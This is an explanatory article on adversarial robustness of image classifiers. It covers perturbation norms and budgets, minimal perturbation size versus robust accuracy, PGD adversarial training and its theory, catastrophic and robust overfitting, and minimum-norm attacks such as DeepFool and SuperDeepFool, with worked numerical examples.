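# Perturbation size as a measure of adversarial robustness, and why adversarial training raises it

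## Perturbations, norms and adversarial training

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Classifiers that do very well on ordinary pictures often fail on pictures that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. Researchers call the alteration an adversarial perturbation and the altered picture an adversarial example. The size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error is a common measure of a classifier's robustness. Adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from perturbed pictures, is the best-known method for increasing that size.

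A picture x is stored as a list of d numbers between 0 and 1. A neural network computes a score f_c(x), called a logit, for each class c and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 and keeps their order, so people read them as probabilities. If a picture gets the logits 4.1 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and −1.0 for "truck", the network predicts "cat", with softmax values of about 71%, 29% and under 1%. Adding a perturbation δ that lowers the cat score by 0.5 and raises the dog score by 0.5 changes the prediction to "dog". The two scores are equal somewhere between x and x + δ. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie.

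Two groups reported the weakness in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, altered a handwritten "3" until a linear classifier classified it as a "7", and evaded a linear malware detector almost every time by adding five to ten keywords to a malicious PDF file. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that some of these altered photographs looked identical to the originals, and that the same altered picture often fooled several networks.

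Random noise does far less damage than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that, for linear classifiers, random noise has to be larger than an adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to √d to change the classification, where d is the number of input values. For a small colour picture with 3,072 values, √d is about 55.

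### Measuring the size of a perturbation

A norm is a rule that turns a perturbation, which is a list of d changes, into a single size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1 the formula adds up the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it gives ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows without limit, the result approaches the largest absolute change, which is the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ0 "norm" doesn't quite fit the formula. It counts the values that differ. Here are all four measures for two perturbations of a picture with only four values.

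| Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The two perturbations are equally large in ℓ2. The concentrated one is smaller in ℓ0 and ℓ1, and the evenly spread one is smaller in ℓ∞. For colour images, ℓ0 can also be counted in different ways, because each pixel has three values (red, green and blue). Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its values changes, while other authors count the values separately.

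The most familiar limit in image research is 8/255 in ℓ∞. Computers usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get the scale from 0 to 1. A limit of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets an attacker move every value up or down by at most 8 of the 255 steps. Such a limit is the budget, written ε. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has pictures of 32×32 pixels, so d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. The longest perturbation within the budget moves every value by the full amount, and its ℓ2 length is

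$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 55.4\times 0.0314\approx 1.74.$$

The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is much shorter than that, at 0.5 (Croce and Hein, 2020, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*). Spread evenly over 3,072 values, a perturbation of that length changes each value by a little over 2 steps. If it is concentrated on a single value, it changes that value by 127 steps, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget permits. Neither budget contains the other, so a perturbation size means little without knowing the norm.

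A perturbation's size also means little without the picture's dimensions. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, Croce and Hein list an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 figure. Yet on a 224×224-pixel picture, a common input size for ImageNet models, that budget allows an ℓ2 length of up to about 6.1.

These budgets are conventions, and not everyone accepts them. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong on CIFAR-10, because even simple detectors catch nearly all the resulting pictures. Budgets also have a hard upper limit, because an attacker who may change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey that no classifier can identify.

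Norms are a stand-in for what a person would notice, but Carlini and Wagner concede that none of them matches human perception. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, still defend using norms, because a model that fails within a norm budget will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks. They do not claim the reverse, that robustness within the budget implies robustness to realistic attacks.

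### The smallest perturbation and the fixed budget

Let y be the correct label of x. The minimal perturbation size at x, in a chosen norm, is

$$r_p(x)=\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta)\neq y,\qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d.$$

This measure is the norm of the smallest perturbation that makes the prediction wrong and still leaves a valid picture. Researchers also call it the margin or the robustness radius. For a correctly classified input, it is the distance to the nearest part of the decision boundary between the correct class and any other class.

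For a linear classifier with two classes, the distance from an input to the decision boundary has an exact formula. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the ℓ2 distance as |f(x)| divided by the length of the weight vector. Take f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, with the sign of f deciding the class, and the input (0.5, 0.5). The score is 1.5 and the weight vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the boundary is 0.3 away. The shortest path meets the boundary at a right angle, at (0.32, 0.26). In ℓ∞ the same boundary is only 0.21 away, because x₁ and x₂ can each decrease by that amount. In ℓ1 it is 0.375 away, and the smallest change that reaches it is entirely in x₂, which has the larger weight. Deep networks have curved boundaries and no such formula, so evaluators have to search for the nearest boundary point.

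Definitions of minimal perturbation size differ in how they treat inputs the model already misclassifies, and this affects averages. Fawzi and colleagues use the smallest change that switches the predicted label, whether or not that label was correct. The formula above requires only a wrong label, so a misclassified input has a minimal perturbation size of zero. For a model with 80% accuracy, the size is then zero for a fifth of the test inputs. Some papers leave those inputs out to avoid this.

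An evaluator can measure the smallest perturbation that succeeds, or fix a budget and count how many inputs survive it. Both approaches go back to 2013. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the closest misclassified picture. Biggio and colleagues fixed a maximum distance and looked for the most confident error inside it, because a sample that only just crosses the boundary is easy to stop by shifting the detector's threshold slightly. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts modern attacks into the same two families, minimum-norm and fixed-budget. Evaluators usually summarise minimum-norm attacks by the mean or median perturbation size, and fixed-budget attacks by their success rate.

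The fixed-budget question leads to robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write it in terms of the minimal perturbation size, here for a test set of n inputs:

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[\,r_p(x_i)>\varepsilon\,\right]$$

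The bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the inputs whose nearest error lies outside the budget. At ε = 0 the result is clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unmodified inputs.

The minimal perturbation sizes of all the inputs therefore determine robust accuracy at any budget, but many different sets of sizes can give the same robust accuracy at one budget. Suppose that on five test inputs, model A has minimal ℓ∞ sizes of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, while model B has 0, 0.028, 0.029, 0.030 and 0.030. Both have 80% clean accuracy. At a budget of 8/255 (0.031), model A has 40% robust accuracy and model B has 0%, so model A is more robust by this measure. But model B is more robust by median size, which is 0.029 for model B and 0.02 for model A. Public rankings mostly use robust accuracy at a fixed budget, including RobustBench, the standard leaderboard,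 built by Croce and colleagues (2020).

In practice nobody computes either quantity exactly for a large network. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the minimal perturbation size, because a smaller perturbation may also work. A weak attack can therefore make a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein re-tested published defences on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, their fixed set of four attacks, and one defence's robust accuracy fell from the reported 66.9% to 26.93%. A lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation below some size can work, which is much harder to obtain.

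Results also depend on what the attacker knows. Unless stated otherwise, the experiments below use the white-box setting, in which the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. Carlini and colleagues justify this setting with a principle from cryptography, that a defence should not rely on keeping its method secret. They add that white-box robustness implies robustness against attackers who know less, but not the reverse. Carlini and Wagner point out that an outsider who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack that, and transfer the attack to the original model.

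### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to make a loss L small on average over the training data. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. In the example above, the loss is about 0.35 if the picture shows a cat and about 1.25 if it shows a dog. A model trained this way on only unmodified data is called a standard model.

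Szegedy and colleagues had already tried training on adversarial examples, but each example required an expensive optimisation of its own, which made the method impractical at the time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it workable with a cheaper search, and stated precisely what the training should achieve:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\ \right]$$

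For each training picture, the inner maximisation finds the perturbation within the budget that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation then chooses weights that keep the average of this worst-case loss low. If the worst-case loss at x is below ln 2, about 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half under every allowed perturbation, so the minimal perturbation size at x exceeds ε.

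Mądry and colleagues carry out the inner search by projected gradient descent, or PGD. (Strictly it climbs, since the aim is to raise the loss.) For one picture it goes as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget, so that each value lies at most ε from its original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. Its sign shows, for each value, whether an increase would raise or lower the loss.
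3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back: reset any value that has strayed more than ε from its original to the edge of the permitted range, and keep it between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and pass the final picture to the training step, with its correct label.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale and seven steps of size 2. A pixel value that starts at 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128; if a step takes it to 129, the projection returns it to 128. Seven steps cover up to 14 of the 16 units in that range, so the search can cross most of it wherever it starts. Each search needs seven gradient computations before the usual one that updates the weights, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation.

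The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy takes a single large step of size ε, so it needs much less computation than PGD. But when Mądry and colleagues trained networks on examples made this way with a large ε, the networks overfitted to those examples and had no resistance to PGD.

The loss has many separate peaks, so how well PGD solves the inner problem has to be tested by experiment. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times around each of several images. The peaks they found were far apart but had very similar heights, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but acknowledged that a few isolated higher peaks could still exist. For the outer step, Danskin's theorem justifies updating the weights with the gradient at the worst-case perturbation, but its assumptions do not strictly hold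 for these networks. The worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

Adversarial training greatly increased accuracy under attack but reduced clean accuracy. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a standard network had 99.2% clean accuracy and only 6.4% against the single-step attack at ε = 0.3. After adversarial training, clean accuracy was 98.8%, and accuracy against the strongest PGD attack was 89.3%. Results were weaker on CIFAR-10, where the adversarially trained network had 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with standard training. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes failed to learn the task and predicted the same class for every input.

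Mądry and colleagues also attacked the finished networks with budgets other than the one used in training. Accuracy was the same or higher at smaller budgets. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the budget passed 0.3.

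## Why adversarial training should push the decision boundary away

A linear classifier changes its prediction when a perturbation closes the gap between the top score and another class's score. The distance to the decision boundary is therefore that gap divided by the fastest rate at which a perturbation can close it. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, give the formula for a classifier with scores f_j(x) = w_j·x that predicts class c. Leaving aside the limits on pixel values, it is

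$$r_p(x)=\min_{j\neq c}\frac{(w_c-w_j)\cdot x}{\|w_c-w_j\|_q},\qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1.$$

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. ℓ2 is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can change every value by the full amount, so the absolute weights add up. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget does best by using all of it on the value with the largest absolute weight, so only that weight matters. In the earlier example, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 at (0.5, 0.5), dividing the gap of 1.5 by the dual norms 5, 7 and 4 gives the same distances as before: 0.3 in ℓ2, 0.21 in ℓ∞ and 0.375 in ℓ1.

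A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but close to a given picture its gradient does the same job. The gradient of a score lists how fast the score changes as each pixel value changes. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, replace each score by its straight-line approximation at x. Their estimate of the distance to the boundary between classes i and j is

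$$\tilde r_p(x)=\frac{|f_i(x)-f_j(x)|}{\|\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f_j(x)\|_q}.$$

The class with the second-highest score does not always have the nearest decision boundary. In the earlier cat picture, the dog score is 0.9 below the cat score. If the gradient of that gap has an ℓ2 length of 3, the estimated distance to the dog boundary is 0.9/3 = 0.3. The truck score is 5.1 below the cat score, but if the gradient of that gap has length 20, the estimated distance to the truck boundary is only 5.1/20 ≈ 0.26.

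This first-order estimate can be too high or too low because the gradient changes on the way to the boundary. Hein and Andriushchenko obtain a guarantee by using the steepest gradient within some radius of the picture. Suppose the cat-minus-dog gap is 0.9, and its gradient has length 3 at the picture but reaches 6 within a radius of 0.15. Then the dog score cannot overtake the cat score within 0.9/6 = 0.15, which is half the first-order estimate. The steepest gradient is hard to bound. Hein and Andriushchenko derive a bound for networks with one hidden layer and say that the computation required grows rapidly with more layers.

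### Confidence and distance

Multiplying all the logits by ten makes a network far more confident but leaves every minimal perturbation size unchanged. In the cat example, the cross-entropy loss falls from 0.35 to about 0.0001, while the gap grows from 0.9 to 9 and the gradient from 3 to 30, so their ratio is still 0.3. The exact distance doesn't change either, because tied scores remain tied when both are multiplied by ten.

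Standard training can therefore lower its loss without moving the boundary. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) includes a short proof that once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its logits by any number above 1 lowers the cross-entropy loss. Standard training can still increase the distance from examples to the boundary. Elsayed and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Soudry and colleagues that gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the solution with the largest margin for linear classifiers, but the proof does not extend to deep networks.

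High confidence can also make a model look more robust than it is. When the correct class has a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is so small that a computer rounds it to zero. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein describe a published CIFAR-10 model for which nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, so PGD made almost no progress. When they divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predictions, the same attack estimated robustness much more accurately.

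Adversarial training changes what confidence is worth. For a linear classifier with two classes the inner maximisation has an exact solution. The worst perturbation within the budget reduces the score gap s by ε times the dual norm of the weights. Since s equals the distance r times that same norm, the worst-case gap is

$$s-\varepsilon\|w\|_q=\|w\|_q\,(r-\varepsilon).$$

If the distance r to the boundary is smaller than the budget ε, r − ε is negative, so larger weights make the worst-case gap more negative. The table shows the loss for the example above, whose ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is 0.21, before and after multiplying the scores by ten.

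| | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss, ε = 0.1 | Worst-case loss, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.04 |
| Scores × 10 | under 0.000001 | 0.0003 | 6.00 |

At ε = 0.3, the extra confidence raises the loss almost sixfold. The surest way to reduce the loss is to rotate the weights so that the boundary moves away from the input. At ε = 0.1, the boundary is already farther away than the perturbation can reach, so extra confidence lowers the loss.

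### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a small statistical model to show where a decision boundary can move and what is lost when it does. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean shifted very slightly towards the label. With d = 10,000 and a mean of 0.03y, each of these features has the same sign as y only about 51% of the time.

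The average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that uses only this average is right about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses only the strong feature.

An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.06 can move each weak feature by 0.06 against the label, which changes the mean of the average from 0.03y to −0.03y. The averaging classifier's accuracy then falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. The same shift doesn't change the output of a classifier that uses only the sign of the strong feature, because that feature is +1 or −1 and has to move by 1 to reach zero. The ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary is typically 0.03 for the averaging classifier, compared with 1 for the strong-feature classifier.

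Tsipras and colleagues prove that the trade-off in this model applies to every classifier. If the attacker's budget is at least twice the weak features' mean, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δ·p/(1 − p), where p is the reliability of the strong feature. When p = 0.95, p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 99.9% clean accuracy can have at most 1.9%. More training data would not raise these limits, because the proof concerns the distribution itself and not a sample from it.

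They also prove that the training method determines which classifier results. The proof uses a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss penalises inputs on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The proof requires slightly stronger weak features, with a mean of at least 0.04 when d = 10,000. Standard training then gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training puts zero weight on every weak feature and gives 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy for any attack budget below 1.

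Weak features drop out because they reduce the worst-case gap. A unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.03 to the average gap, but an attacker with a budget of 0.06 takes away 0.06, for a net loss of 0.03. A unit of weight on the strong feature adds 0.9 on average (0.95 minus 0.05) and loses the same 0.06, for a net gain of 0.84. Adversarial training therefore lowers accuracy and increases the distance to the decision boundary by changing which features the classifier uses.

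Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a linear classifier that separates handwritten fives from sevens. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that hardly correlate with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. When they then used standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels, the resulting classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. This suggests that, at least for this simple task, robustness depends more on which features the classifier uses than on how they are selected.

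Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy in deep networks too. In the same paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, clean accuracy fell from 92.2% with standard training to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% with adversarial training at ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Mixing unmodified images into each batch at the largest budget raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%. With very few training examples, however, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST.

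Whether photographs impose such a trade-off is a separate question. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if examples of different classes always lie at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust at radius r. This is consistent with the result of Tsipras and colleagues, because the weak features in their model follow overlapping normal distributions, which leave no gap between the two classes. Training may also fail to find a good classifier that exists. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect classifier may exist for a real dataset, but they expect networks to use fragile features anyway.

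### Training budgets below and above the distance

The algebra for linear classifiers clearly shows why the boundary should move away from an input. In a deep network, however, a training step that lowers the worst-case loss can still bring the boundary closer. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) worked out when this can happen in *MMA Training*. They define the loss as the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, which is negative for a correct prediction and zero on the boundary.

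In their example, the input is a single number that the attacker can only increase. The curve of the loss against the size of the increase starts below zero, rises, and crosses zero at the minimal perturbation size, say 0.02.

If the training budget is also 0.02, a training step that lowers the worst-case loss pulls the curve below zero at that point, so the crossing has to move to the right. If the budget is 0.05, the step lowers the curve at 0.05, where it is already above zero, perhaps from 3 to 2.5. The same fall in worst-case loss can occur whether the curve falls at 0.02, which moves the crossing to the right, or rises there, which moves it to the left, perhaps to 0.015.

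With a budget of 0.01, the step might lower the curve at 0.01 from −2 to −2.5. The curve then reaches −2 somewhere beyond 0.01 and crosses zero further out still. Ding and colleagues prove the general version for any number of dimensions, assuming the update lowers the worst-case loss at that input.

| Training budget | What the update raises | The minimal perturbation size itself |
|---|---|---|
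| Equal to the minimal perturbation size | The size itself | Cannot shrink |
| Below it | A lower bound on the size | Stays above the budget, but may shrink |
| Above it | An upper bound on the size | May grow or shrink |

The theorem applies to single steps. Training with a budget larger than the current distance to the boundary can still succeed eventually, because once the worst-case loss within the budget is below zero, the boundary lies outside the budget, regardless of the steps taken. But training may stall before the loss falls that far.

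Practical adversarial training uses cross-entropy, for which the theorem holds only approximately. Ding and colleagues replace the highest wrong score with a smooth maximum over all the wrong scores. The smoothed loss differs from the original by at most the logarithm of the number of wrong classes, about 2.2 for ten classes. Its gradient points in the same direction as the cross-entropy gradient, so a suitably small step that lowers one loss also lowers the other. They conclude that adversarial training with cross-entropy approximately maximises a lower bound on the distance, provided the budget is no larger than a slightly stricter version of that distance.

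The experiments fit the theory. They tracked the minimal perturbation sizes of 500 CIFAR-10 training images, estimated after every epoch (one pass through the training data) of adversarial training with a fixed ℓ2 budget of 2.5. The sizes began near zero and grew on average, but training mostly increased those that were already large. At the end, 37.8% of the images still had a size below 0.05, while some others had passed 2.5.

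Ding and colleagues' own method, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, sets each picture's budget to its current estimated distance from the decision boundary, up to a cap. It left 20.4% of the pictures with distances below 0.05. Against ℓ∞ attacks, it helped mainly at large test budgets. A model trained with a cap of 32/255 had 47.2% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 18.9% at 16/255, compared with 46.5% and 12.3% for ordinary adversarial training with a budget of 8/255. Their clean accuracies were similar, at 84.4% and 85.1%.

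Training with a very large fixed budget of 24/255 gave about 10% accuracy on all pictures, even unmodified ones, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. When Ding and colleagues instead increased the budget from zero to 24/255 over the first 50 epochs, training reached 58.4% clean accuracy and 41.1% robust accuracy at 8/255. The theory predicts this, since a small initial budget is less than the distance from more of the pictures to the decision boundary.

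### A flatter loss

Curvature is the other thing that separates the first-order estimate from the true distance. If the loss bends upwards away from the picture, an attacker reaches the boundary sooner than the gradient at the picture suggests. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, quantify the effect for two classes by approximating the loss with a quadratic function. Let g be the gradient of the loss at x, c the amount by which the loss has to rise before the prediction changes, and ν the largest curvature in any direction (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives). Then the ℓ2 distance is at least

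$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right).$$

As the curvature ν approaches zero, the bound approaches the first-order estimate, c/‖g‖. With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 0.5, the bound is 0.5 for a flat loss, 0.25 at a curvature of 8 and 0.1 at a curvature of 80. It is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. In a CIFAR-10 network, the cosine between the gradient and that direction averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

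Adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) reports an average input curvature of about 600 for a standard CIFAR-10 model, compared with 2.9 and 0.7 for two models adversarially trained on perturbations from different minimum-norm attacks.

Part of that drop comes from scale, because multiplying a function by ten also multiplies its curvature by ten. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues therefore also divide the curvature by the length of the gradient. This normalised curvature is 74 for the standard model and 4.3 and 1.7 for the other two, a reduction of about 17 and 45 times instead of 200 and 800. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) found a reduction of more than a thousand times on its own models. The direction of the change is well established, but its size seems to depend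 heavily on the models.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether the flatness causes the larger distance or is a by-product by training networks with a penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. Under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 network had 0.0% robust accuracy after standard training, 36.3% with the curvature penalty and 43.7% after adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 94.9%, 81.2% and 79.4%, respectively. Flattening the loss therefore produced most, but not all, of the robustness in this test.

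A flatter loss also makes a one-step attack nearly as effective as a many-step attack, because the gradient hardly changes along the way. At 4/255, the standard ResNet-18 kept 38.0% accuracy against the one-step fast gradient sign method and 0.2% against 20-step PGD. After adversarial fine-tuning, it kept 61.0% and 56.9%. However, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that a small gradient is weak evidence of robustness by itself, because it can make gradient-based attacks fail even when a small perturbation would succeed.

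### What can go wrong

The argument so far has assumed that training finds the worst perturbation in the budget. In practice, it finds one that raises the loss but may not be the worst. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so it gives no guarantee about the perturbations the search missed.

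A network can suddenly lose its robustness to stronger attacks while remaining robust to the attack used in training. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against the one-step fast gradient sign method at 8/255. Within a single epoch, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the network remained robust to the one-step attack. *SORA* (2026) describes the same failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, and notes that it is more common with one-step than multi-step attacks.

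Pan repeated the run and saved the network every 100 batches. Over the 100 batches in which the collapse happened, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The one-step attack and PGD pushed pictures in similar directions before the collapse, with a cosine of 0.82, but the cosine was 0.00 afterwards. The training attack no longer did anything, so the network was in effect learning from unmodified pictures.

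The collapse barely showed in the training loss. When Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a robust running average to the collapsed network, the loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by roughly three quarters. Even a three-step PGD attack was misleading, because it gave 86% robust accuracy for a network that the ten-step attack broke. Pan prevented the collapse in all runs by modifying the training loss and resetting the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images dropped.

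Even with a thorough search for adversarial examples, training can increase the distance to the decision boundary for the training pictures only. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) documents this second problem, called robust overfitting. Robust error on test pictures reaches its lowest point partway through training, then rises by 8.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 22.8 on ImageNet by the end.

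Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and found that test robustness peaked at epoch 108, although robust error on the training pictures kept falling. This overfitting was worse at a training budget of 8/255 than at 2/255. They attribute it to the network dropping features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help to tell a car from a frog, but they also raise the truck score, so late in training the network lowers its loss further by ignoring them. Across several datasets and architectures, the most robust checkpoints used more shared features than the overfitted ones. This correlation fits the explanation but does not rule out others. Stopping at the best checkpoint on held-out pictures avoids much of the loss in robustness.

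Even when the search succeeds and the result carries over to new pictures, the objective ensures a distance only up to the training budget. Once every perturbed training picture gets the right label, training can lower the worst-case loss by enlarging the logits, as in standard training, without moving the boundary further. Ding and colleagues observed that some distances do exceed the budget, but this is a side effect. A larger budget can also push the boundary too far, past pictures that really belong to another class.

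The argument that adversarial training pushes the boundary away also applies only to the norm used in training. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the averaging classifier spreads its weight evenly over 10,000 features, so its weights have an ℓ1 norm of 1 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.01. Its typical distance to the boundary is therefore 0.03 in ℓ∞ but 3 in ℓ2. The strong-feature classifier has a distance of 1 in both norms. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget replaces the first classifier with the second, which raises the typical ℓ∞ distance from 0.03 to 1 but cuts the ℓ2 distance from 3 to 1.

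## How the smallest perturbation is estimated

A successful attack gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest perturbation, and a proof of robustness gives a lower limit.

For example, suppose a classifier takes two input values and computes the score f(x) = x₁² + x₂ − 0.5, where a positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. The input (1, 0.75) has a score of 1.25. The gradient of the score is (2x₁, 1), and since x₁ cannot exceed 1, its length never exceeds √5. Therefore, no perturbation shorter than 1.25/√5 ≈ 0.56 in ℓ2 can bring the score down to zero. An attacker who changes the input to (0.7, 0) gets a score of −0.01 with a perturbation of length 0.81, so the minimal perturbation size is between 0.56 and 0.81. It is 0.707, the distance from the input to the nearest boundary point, (0.5, 0.25).

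Nearly all perturbation sizes published for large networks are upper limits on the smallest perturbation, because exact verification is practical only for small networks. How close such a limit is to the true minimum depends on how good the search is.

### DeepFool and the right angle

DeepFool builds on the exact formula for linear classifiers. With two classes, it replaces the score near the current point x_i with its straight-line approximation and takes the shortest step that would bring the approximation to zero:

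$$\text{step}=-\frac{f(x_i)}{\|g\|_2^2}\,g,\qquad \text{where } g=\nabla f(x_i).$$

It then recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats until the label changes. In the example, the gradient at (1, 0.75) is (2, 1), with a squared length of 5, so the first step is −(1.25/5)·(2, 1) = (−0.5, −0.25), which leads to (0.5, 0.5). The score there is 0.25 instead of zero because the gradient shrinks along the step. The second step leads to (0.375, 0.375) and the third to (0.3675, 0.365), where the score is below 0.0001. The steps add up to a perturbation of length 0.74, about 5% more than the minimum.

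With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to every other class's boundary at each step and moves towards the nearest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 so that it crosses the boundary. DeepFool usually took fewer than three steps on their networks. They acknowledge that the method is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation.

The shortest ℓ2 perturbation must meet the boundary at a right angle, unless the limits on pixel values prevent it. At any other angle, a small move along the boundary would bring the point closer to the original input. DeepFool's perturbation in the example is 22 degrees away from the perpendicular. The error is much larger in deep networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the perpendicular, which should be 1, on three CIFAR-10 models. It was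 0.89 for LeNet, a small network, but only 0.14 for a ResNet-18 and 0.21 for a larger network. DeepFool also tended to overshoot the boundary. The researchers could typically shrink its perturbations by almost a tenth before the network returned to its original prediction.

Their attack, SuperDeepFool, adds a correction. Once DeepFool has reached a boundary point x̃, the attack computes the direction w perpendicular to the boundary there and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along w:

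$$x_{\text{new}}=x_0+\frac{(\tilde x-x_0)\cdot w}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

In the example, w is (0.735, 1) and the new point is (0.594, 0.198). The score at this point is still slightly positive, so DeepFool runs again from there and reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.718. A second round reduces the distance to 0.709. On a CIFAR-10 network, the correction lowered the median perturbation size from 0.15 to 0.10 and raised the number of gradient computations from 14 to 32. Projecting after every DeepFool step gave a higher median of 0.13.

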